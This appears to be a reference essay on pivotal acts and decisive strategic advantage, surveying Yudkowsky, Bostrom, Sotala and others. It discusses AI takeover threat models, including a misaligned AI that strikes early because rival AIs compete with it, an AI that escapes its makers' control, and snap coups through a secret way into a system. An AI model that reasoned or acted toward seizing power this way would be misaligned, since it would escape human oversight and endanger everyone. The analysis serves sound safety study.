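# Pivotal acts and decisive advantage: whether one party with advanced AI could reshape the world before others can respond

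## Background: why a lead in AI might be unlike other technological leads

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that the first party to build AI far stronger than anyone else's will gain enough power to decide the world's future alone. That party could be a state, a company, a small group of people or the AI system itself. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely, if it chooses to. A pivotal act is an action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. People who fear such an advantage and people who hope for such an act both assume that a lead in AI could give its holder a kind of power that earlier technological leads almost never gave.

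### Superintelligence, takeoff and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, not just in one field. In the autumn of 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Yet Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, grants that current systems manage such feats without being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of inquiry. A superintelligence could do both, and would also far outperform the best humans in engineering, persuasion and military planning.

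An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for one in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The value of a lead in AI depends largely on how long each round of improvement takes and whether the gains shrink from one round to the next, both of which Good's passage leaves open.

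Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. The length matters because it determines how much time everyone else has to notice, copy or interfere. Usage of these terms varies. The LessWrong entry *ai takeoff* uses "hard takeoff" for a rise within minutes, days or months, which is close to "fast". Other people have used "slow" to mean smooth, without a sudden jump. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI contributes to AI research throughout the takeoff rather than only near the end.

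The frontrunner is the party with the most advanced AI at a given time. That AI may not be aligned, meaning that it may not pursue what its makers or users intend. A party could build the first superintelligence and be unable to direct it.

### From a lead in AI to control of the world

Spelled out, the argument makes six claims:

1. One party gets ahead in AI.
2. Its lead grows, or at least lasts.
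3. The lead in AI becomes a large lead in technology generally, including weapons, surveillance and industry.
4. That technology lead is enough to overcome rivals who are armed.
5. The rivals cannot respond in time.
6. The holder uses the advantage.

A lead in AI can be measured in two ways. The calendar lead is how long a follower needs to reach the AI capability that the frontrunner has now. The technology lead is the gap between the two parties' technology, measured in years of progress at the ordinary historical pace. A calendar lead of six months may be a technology lead of six months or much more, depending on how fast the frontrunner has been progressing.

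Six claims can be unlikely to all hold even when each looks likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. With 90 percent for each claim it is 53 percent, and with 50 percent it is under 2 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would not be independent. For instance, a fast takeoff would make a lead more likely to grow and leave rivals less time, so someone confident of a fast takeoff can reasonably be more confident of several claims at once.

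### Why earlier leads seldom went this far

Countries and companies have long held technological leads, but few of those leads came close to settling the world's future. The most serious exceptions come from colonial conquest. Among powers of comparable strength, the technology usually spread. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made existing fleets look obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany began building comparable ships the following year. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Knowledge spreads from the leader to others through trade, publication, imitation and theft, a process called diffusion.

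Rivals also joined forces against the leader. A visible lead gives neighbours a reason to do so, and a power that is stronger than any one of them is often weaker than all of them together. Napoleon's France had an edge in mass conscription and army organisation. After France defeated it in 1806, Prussia reformed its army partly on the French example, and by 1813 it was fighting France alongside Russia, Austria, Britain and Sweden.

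Both responses take time, which rivals usually had. New technology arrived slowly enough that a follower a few years behind could still compete. Even the most important inventions required long periods of building and learning before they changed much. The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

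### What would differ if AI did the research

Research has always depended on people, and the supply of researchers grows slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of total research effort worldwide at under 5 percent a year. They estimate that the cognitive labour AI systems can supply is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, a figure they reach by multiplying several trends. The computation used in notable training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year. Improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools and longer reasoning, add perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Together, these trends increase effective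 computation for the best models more than thirtyfold a year. Some of these inputs are uncertain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent confidence interval for the growth in training computation runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

While AI does only a small fraction of the world's research, even very fast growth in AI research barely increases the total. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, total research grows at roughly the rate of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could then happen in less than ten years.

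To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. This version understates the difficulty because it speeds up people too, whereas in reality they would go on thinking, talking and voting at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

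The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted about four years, shows how faster research could affect a lead. If research had run ten times faster in both countries, the monopoly would have lasted some five months, and the Soviet Union would have been no worse off. If only American research had sped up, the Soviet bomb would still have arrived in 1949, but the United States would by then have made forty years' worth of technological progress. The argument that a lead in AI would be different therefore depends on the frontrunner speeding up its research in a way that others can't match, at least for a while. Under that condition, the usual checks on a leader weaken together. Followers copy technology that is obsolete by the time they have it, and a coalition has to form through slow diplomacy against an opponent whose capabilities change every month.

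The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be strongest where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and weaker where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics. AI research is closer to the first group, since much of it consists of writing code and running it, although running it takes a lot of hardware. This is why a feedback loop confined to software attracts special interest. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil describes how such a loop would work. The stock of computing hardware stays fixed, but better AIs find ways to use it more efficiently, and those gains produce better AIs. The loop continues over many orders of magnitude before it stops. A company might then make something like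 ten years of progress in six months without building any new data centres.

The main technical dispute is whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Ideas tend to get harder to find, so each advance has to speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next. If it doesn't, AI still helps, but the extra speedup fades. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The essay is from September 2026, before the most detailed outside look at the question so far.

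### How near it seemed in late 2026

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning. On November 16, Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, was much more doubtful but did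 not dismiss the possibility. In the November 27 debate, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### Where the argument could break

Perhaps no party will ever gain or keep a clear lead. The researcher Karthik Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), points to Google DeepMind, which many observers had counted out of the race but which roughly caught up in public models during the autumn of 2026. Catching up should have been hard if better internal AI gave OpenAI and Anthropic a self-reinforcing lead, though Tadepalli allows that a gap between unreleased models probably remains. Even some people who expect takeoff soon doubt that the frontrunner could keep its technology to itself. Christiano thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to stop a very powerful model,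 or the techniques behind it, from leaking. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

A lasting lead in AI might also not produce a large lead in other fields. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research, which would make experiments far easier to run without making the models dramatically different in nature. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that humans will still do the essential, hard-to-formalise work between tasks, which will slow down the rest. Tadepalli points out that METR measured the automation of AI research at one company, which leaves open whether an excellent automated AI researcher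 would quickly lead to an AI that excels at everything. Skill in other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect inside a data centre.

Technology is also only part of power. A state decades behind in science may still have nuclear missiles ready to launch, and the frontrunner would have to neutralise them or persuade that state not to fire. Rivals could also bargain, sabotage or threaten while the lead is still small, provided they see it coming. The evidence on whether they would is mixed. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. Yet when METR measured a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, the result was public within weeks, on a website that foreign intelligence services can read.

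Finally, it is not obvious who would be in a position to use the advantage. Segal writes that companies with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. But governments can coerce these companies. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its model. A government that took over such a system would also face the problem of alignment. According to Patel, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. If control fails, the advantage no longer belongs to the party that won the race and may belong to the AI.

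## What counts as a pivotal act

A well-meaning frontrunner with an overwhelming advantage would still have to act, and most good deeds, even very large ones, would not reduce the danger from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted a term for those that would. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, whose articles the forum LessWrong now hosts, defines them as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nearly everything people do stops mattering on that timescale, except what decides whether civilisation survives and what shapes it afterwards. An existential catastrophe is the opposite, an event that makes a large negative difference a billion years later.

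### A guarded term and its looser uses

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he asks people not to stretch it because he expects them to want to. In one of his examples, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Making something smarter than people safe is hard, and a researcher who tries may have nothing to show for it. A paper on how robotic cars will put truck drivers out of work is much easier to finish. The applicant can then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Every link is possible, so the paper has some influence on the far future, but so does almost anything else. Yudkowsky objects that people give money because the stakes are enormous, and the money then goes to ordinary research. Readers can recognize such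 arguments by the step where the proposed work becomes one of many contributions to something broadly good, such as economic growth or friendliness between nations.

The term's meaning has changed. According to Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the term dates from 2015 but spread quickly only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Originally "pivotal" covered any event that settled the world's fate or drastically changed the odds, for good or ill, so an AI destroying humanity counted as a pivotal event. This was awkward in conversation, because the answer to how hard pivotal acts are depended heavily on whether destroying the world counted. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the term's entry to cover only good events. The new text attributes the shift to "AI alignment researchers". One reader, replying to Raemon, suspected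 that this meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

Outside that circle, most people picked up the phrase from context. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* says the phrase typically means a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that aims to sharply reduce the risk from AI, usually by delaying AI progress or stopping others from building dangerous systems. In this looser sense, even a human attack on a single AI laboratory might count. AISafety.info says it would not count for Yudkowsky, who meant acts that use powerful AI, though the Arbital definition doesn't mention AI and its examples include enhancing human intelligence. The researcher Andrew Critch opposes planning for such acts, and his *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) criticizes a more specific plan, in which one team with safe AI forcibly shuts down all the others.

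Other people have stretched the term to cover more kinds of helpful action. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on using AI systems that only make predictions, suggests possible pivotal acts such as doing safety research, finding the arguments most likely to persuade people to slow down, and earning a fortune by forecasting technology and spending it on safety. Yudkowsky, by contrast, lists making a billion dollars on the stock market among the events that do not count.

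### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky compares the development of AI to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. The other cards are lesser systems, such as chess programs, trading software and voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game.

The metaphor is a response to the common argument that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because customers want assistants. An assistant is a non-ace, and dealing one leaves the aces in the deck. In an ordinary pack of 52 cards, with two red and two black aces, it takes 10.6 cards on average to reach the first ace. Adding 48 more non-aces raises the average to 20.2, but the chance that the first ace is red is still one half.

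A card that raises the share of red aces among those still to come from 10 percent to 90 percent is pivotal, even though the game continues after it. Yudkowsky grants that a card raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable, but he doesn't count it as pivotal because the nature of the game would be the same. Dealing 1 percent faster or slower doesn't count either. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better, since it rules out red aces as well as black ones.

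Yudkowsky gives no threshold between a gain of one point and a gain of eighty. Eighty one-point gains would do as much good as a single pivotal gain of eighty, and a critic who replied to Raemon objected that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions. Yudkowsky defends the category on practical grounds. If anyone could reliably measure how much each project improves humanity's chances, they could compare the numbers and would not need the category. He thinks nobody can, and that without a strict category people will drift towards work that is comfortable and easy to finish.

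### The theorem machine, the fast researchers and the robotic cars

In a dialogue that Yudkowsky drafted, a character called Alice keeps adding restrictions to an imaginary AI until her sceptical colleague Bob agrees that it might be safe. By then it can only produce proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A program checks each proof and then destroys it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Bob then objects that the machine is useless. It could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but alignment research would gain perhaps a week or a month, because the hard part is working out which theorems to prove.

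Alice suggests asking the machine about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Yudkowsky has long listed a proof of it, along with a cure for cancer, among events that are not pivotal. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement. Yudkowsky's classification looks right so far, since the same companies went on competing to build stronger AI and nobody knew any better how to align it. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence was beginning. If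 so, the important development is the existence of a system able to find such a proof, and the proof is only a sign of it.

Some people think the machine is more useful than Bob suggests. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects possible uses in alignment, in answer to the claim that mathematical provers "would not help at all". Under criticism, its author estimated that only two or three of these uses would be practical with systems built before superintelligence. That is enough to refute the claim, but it doesn't make the machine pivotal, because two or three useful tools would still be only a few contributions among many. According to the Arbital entry, MIRI would make the machine a research priority if someone found a use that put people on a direct path to safety.

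In the example that passes, an AI can build molecular machinery but is barred from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. If rivals are six months behind, each researcher has 5,000 years to work before the rivals catch up. The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, so the act neither saves the world nor destroys it. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because it changes what success depends on. Without the device, the same fifty people would be working in a hurry at the same speed as everyone else.

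The example assumes that the right people are uploaded and that they stay sane. Johannes Mayer also uses uploading as an example, but in the discussion under his *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* (2023), he says there are fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading. He also worries that someone who thinks vastly faster than everyone else would be lonely.

Yudkowsky also imagines robotic cars worldwide malfunctioning at once and deliberately running people down. Humanity recovers, and the disaster has some effect on later AI development, but it is not an existential catastrophe, which isn't defined by the number of deaths. A commenter on Mayer's essay proposed a harder case. A misaligned AI tries to seize the world, kills somewhere between tens of thousands and millions of people, and narrowly fails, after which the major powers ban AI development and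 enforce the ban by military means. That outcome would be pivotal. Mayer doubted it would follow, putting the chance at probably under 10 percent, because governments that had just seen how powerful AI was might hurry to build their own. Whether the disaster was pivotal would therefore depend on how governments reacted.

### Melting all the GPUs

The best-known example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes self-replicating nanomachines that would spread through the open air, find the GPUs and melt them.

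Yudkowsky does not propose to do this. He calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that an act would need to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Every pivotal act he knows of is far outside what is politically acceptable, so he picked one that he could truthfully deny wanting. It is also a poor plan technically, because the nanomachines would have to work all over a complicated planet without harming people or vital infrastructure, which would make them needlessly difficult to align. He has said that he has an easier act in mind, and that it would also be politically unacceptable.

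The example is useful for testing alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks how a given method could align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. He says many methods turn out to work only on systems too weak to do this. He dismisses one suggestion, having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, because it would not stop a careless laboratory six months behind. AISafety.info describes another task that MIRI researchers use for the same purpose, in which an AI must produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, then stop, with no unwanted side effects. The task stands in for a pivotal act because an alignment method good enough for the strawberries might be good enough for a pivotal act.

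### Odds, time pressure and control

To count as pivotal, an act only has to drastically improve humanity's odds. People who argue about pivotal acts often confuse this with ending time pressure from rival projects or with gaining lasting control over the world.

Yudkowsky counts enhancing human intelligence as potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. Enhanced people might solve alignment where others would have failed. But enhancement could improve those odds without giving anyone power over anyone else or stopping rival companies from racing, some of them with enhanced staff of their own.

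Suppose a system melts every GPU once and then switches itself off. Competitors can't train large models until factories replace the chips, so the pressure from rivals lifts for a while. Unless somebody uses that time well, everyone then resumes from much the same position, with much the same odds and nobody in charge. For this reason, a commenter on Mayer's essay said that a single round of melting would not count as a pivotal act. The system would have to keep melting new GPUs and withstand or win over the governments that objected. People would also need a way to stop it once they knew how to build aligned AI, or they would lose most of what the future could offer.

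A party can also take control of the world without performing a pivotal act. For example, a government with no interest in AI safety could conquer the world with AI-designed weapons, then license a dozen companies to build superintelligence, and they would race as before. Such a government might be a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and still leave the odds of a good outcome and the time pressure unchanged. Yudkowsky lists even a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology as only a borderline case.

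Mayer nevertheless thinks control is hard to avoid in the end, because preventing misaligned AI from ever arising means constraining the whole world to that extent. Effective regulation would do this as much as nanomachines would. But no one has to hold that control. Mayer imagines an article that spreads easily and explains alignment so clearly that no reader would build a misaligned AI by accident. Publishing it would take only an internet connection, and the constraint would then come from what millions of people understand. This would work only if the article reached everyone who could ever build such an AI and none of them wanted to do harm. It is hopeless as a plan, but it shows that an act could be pivotal without putting anyone in charge.

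Mayer also denies that a pivotal act has to be sudden or a single action. Any sequence of steps can be described as one act, as "uploading a human" already is, so a plan of many small actions over years qualifies if it would very probably save humanity. This definition is broader than the one in Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), where a pivotal act is one large world-changing act and the alternative is many acts by many people and institutions. By Mayer's definition, Critch's alternative would also be a pivotal act if it worked.

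### Does an act that buys little time count?

Raemon wrote his post because people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that delay can qualify if there is a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if some other plan will succeed provided that humanity survives that long. Without such a plan, the act has to allow delay for as long as necessary. Another commenter's default plan was to delay for ten years and solve alignment in that time. This commenter thought the problem would be much easier once people knew what advanced AI looked like, but still too hard to solve within OpenAI's lead at the time, which was about six months.

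In 2024, readers disputed whether an act that buys little time can be pivotal. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) describes a limited AI that removes all outside competition so that a group of people with enhanced intelligence can decide what a final, far more powerful AI should aim at. The group may still have to decide in a hurry for internal reasons, and may choose a terrible goal. The post was originally titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another reader, Martin Randall, replied that the fifty uploaded researchers count even though they may fail, and that a drastic rise in the chance of success is enough under the definition. Wentworth marked his agreement with the correction.

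The post's author changed the title anyway, for a different reason. An AI that shuts down every competitor also makes it more likely that someone successfully builds a superintelligence with a bad goal, and the author thought some such outcomes would be worse than extinction. Launching it might therefore have been a mistake, and the term "pivotal act", as used since 2021, excludes mistakes. Randall's argument about time was stronger. A slower deal does not change which ace comes first, but it can be pivotal if someone uses the delay to replace black aces with red ones. It may be impossible to know at the time whether they will succeed.

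## Decisive strategic advantage: what it is and what it is not

Melting every GPU in the world, and then withstanding the governments that objected, would take more power than any state has today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called power on that scale a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough for an AI project to "achieve complete world domination". Money, allies or surprise could make up part of that lead.

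Bostrom's other term, singleton, describes a world order that such a project might create. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) required a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also included a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. If enough people adopted and enforced it, everyone else would have a reason to join, and the world might act as one without a ruler. In 2014 he defined a singleton by its ability to solve all major global coordination problems, such as arms races.

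A singleton could therefore come about by treaty or by a slow convergence of values, even if no party was ever able to conquer the rest. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form one. He gave no date for this, and it could happen even if nobody wins a race to build AI.

### Comparing the gap with the takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the frontrunner in AI would get a decisive advantage. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* for an online reading group. Bostrom first looks at how far apart competing projects usually are. For six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the fission bomb to missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, he puts the lag between the leader and the next country at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months.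 He then compares these gaps with the length of the takeoff to see whether the frontrunner would finish before the next project started.

Suppose two projects need the same time to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a period called takeoff, and the follower begins takeoff six months after the frontrunner. If takeoff lasts one week, the frontrunner finishes about 25 weeks before the follower begins. If it lasts six months, the frontrunner finishes on the day the follower begins. If it lasts ten years, the follower is nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the frontrunner finishes.

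The frontrunner has a six-month lead in all three cases, but the AI improves by a different amount in those six months. The same lead in time can therefore be a trivial or an overwhelming lead in technology. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would overlap in a slow one.

Overlapping takeoffs don't rule out a decisive advantage, because a takeoff may begin slowly and then speed up. Bostrom imagines two projects that start six months apart, each with a takeoff lasting one year. An AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which it starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else working on it. It becomes a superintelligence three months later. When the frontrunner gets there in month 12, the follower is still three months from its own crossover and relies mainly on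 human researchers.

A ten-year takeoff could end the same way. If the crossover comes three months before the end, a follower six months behind will still be three months short of the crossover when the frontrunner finishes. The gap should therefore be compared with the length of the steepest stretch rather than the total length of the takeoff. Grace adds that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the frontrunner.

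Both quantities in Bostrom's comparison are uncertain. His six lags range from one month to five years, and all come from large state projects that had to build physical things. If the gap were one month instead of six, two projects with six-month takeoffs would overlap for five months. The likely length of the takeoff has also changed since he wrote. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that people who expected a takeoff of hours or weeks often imagined an AI made of explicit code, which could test changes to itself quickly. Language models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects a takeoff of months to years, with several projects going through it at the same time.

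In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano argued that anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is unusual. New technologies normally spread, because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and a small group that keeps its invention to itself does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

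AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a similar objection, that other projects will always be only slightly behind and that coalitions will form against whoever leads. Bostrom's late-crossover example is one reason to disagree with that objection, but it requires a sudden steepening that Christiano doubted.

### Kinds of power that fall short

Economic dominance is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage, because a company could produce most of the world's goods and still have to obey the police. In the discussion below Grace's summary, a reader replied to Christiano that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, since it could target something smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes a great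 deal of equipment and personnel. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to succeed in stealing everyone else's.

A powerful AI also does not necessarily make anyone in particular powerful. Grace imagines an AI whose copies can together do more than all of humanity. If thousands of customers each run copies for their own purposes, the AI has transformed the world without giving any single party control of it. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

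Military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, and people often treat the two as the same. In a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that advocates of an AI race seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz reads both as equivalent to Bostrom's notion, which seems too strong a reading of Amodei. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, but in 1991 the United States had no military equal and still couldn't have disarmed Russia.

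Mateusz also gives examples of superiority that didn't bring control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz calls all three wars abject failures. That is too strong for Iraq, where the old regime never came back. But in both Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces overthrew the government quickly and then struggled for years to do what domination would require, which is to determine what replaced it.

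The ability to destroy is also distinct from a decisive strategic advantage. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. Someone who could release a pathogen that kills nearly everyone, themselves included, could not use that power to rule.

Finally, an advantage may be decisive only for a while. In the one-week takeoff example, the frontrunner has the only superintelligence for 26 weeks, until the follower completes its own takeoff. Bostrom expects the frontrunner to use that time to disable competing projects so that nobody can catch up. If it hesitates or can't find them all, it may end the year as one of two superpowers.

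### Major strategic advantage

An AI or a state could do enormous harm without being able to take over the world. Sotala (2018) therefore introduced a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. A party has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

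A major strategic advantage doesn't require superintelligence. An AI could gain one by being good enough at a single dangerous thing, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It doesn't even require AI, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. By Sotala's definition, several governments have held a major strategic advantage for decades without holding a decisive one.

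The lower threshold also affects when an AI would turn against people. Sotala points out that competition between AIs could lead a hostile AI to act before it was sure to win, contrary to the usual assumption. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over if it acts today. Another year of preparation would raise that to 50 percent if no rival AI stopped it first, but there is a 90 percent chance that one would. Waiting therefore leaves it with a 5 percent chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. It might also have a more modest aim, such as gaining enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs.

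A series of failed takeover attempts by AIs could kill a great many people. It could also make institutions less able to cooperate and plan, which would make a later AI more likely to succeed. So even someone confident that no party will ever gain a decisive advantage has reason to worry about AI.

### Relative to the time and to rivals

A modern army with its supplies intact could probably have conquered any state in the year 1000. Many countries have such an army today, and none rules the world. More generally, according to the EA Forum, technology that would once have been enough for domination may not be enough now.

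For AI, this means no fixed level of ability confers a decisive advantage. A given system might overpower a world whose computers, factories and armies have no comparable AI to defend them, but be only a nuisance in one where everyone runs something almost as good. Christiano thought in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared. He expected the world to be better prepared before human-level AI looked close.

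Whether two parties can have a decisive strategic advantage at the same time depends on the definition. If the holder must be able to succeed whatever anyone else does, at most one party can have it, since two parties can't both dominate the world. But two can have it if the holder only needs to be able to succeed by moving first. For example, two states might each be able to disable all of the other's forces in a surprise attack. Either could take over the world by striking first, but would lose everything if the other struck first. Later in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other, but neither could have gained control by striking first, because both had a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

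### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom treats whether a party has a decisive advantage as a separate question from whether it would use it. The United States, for instance, didn't use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to rule the world. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is an extreme example on a tiny scale. Its few inhabitants have stone-age technology and meet visitors with violence. India could overrun the island in a day, but its government has nothing to gain and would have to hurt people to do it. Mateusz cites the island as evidence that even a vast technological gap may not let the stronger side impose its will without doing morally unacceptable harm, but the example is better evidence about willingness than about ability.

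Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might hold back from using it, and argues that these reasons may not apply to an AI. One is that people benefit less from each additional unit of resources. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no state would risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. On average, both bets leave the gambler with what they started with. An AI that valued the millionth unit of resources as much as the first would be indifferent to such bets, and would accept them if the odds were even slightly better. It might also lack the moral prohibitions and social roles that limit what people are willing to do.

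People are also unsure what would happen. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes an irreversible step without precedent frightening. A superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly. Human conspirators have to worry about each other, while an AI that is a single unified agent does not have this problem. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can shut out the last fifteen. Everyone in the group therefore has some reason to defend the existing rules before this starts.

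These contrasts are weaker than they appear. Bostrom is right that human restraints need not apply to an AI, but they still might. Developers might build an AI that is averse to risk or accepts moral limits, even if they don't know how to do so reliably. A superintelligence could also be uncertain about the things that matter most, such as what a rival is hiding or whether a weapon that nobody has used will work. And an AI that runs as many copies may not be a unified agent, particularly if the copies answer to different people.

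Human restraint may weaken too. The problem of the hundred conspirators arises because seizing power takes many people. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence can override every existing political and military authority. One engineer with a secret way into the system might be enough, and would have few accomplices to fear.

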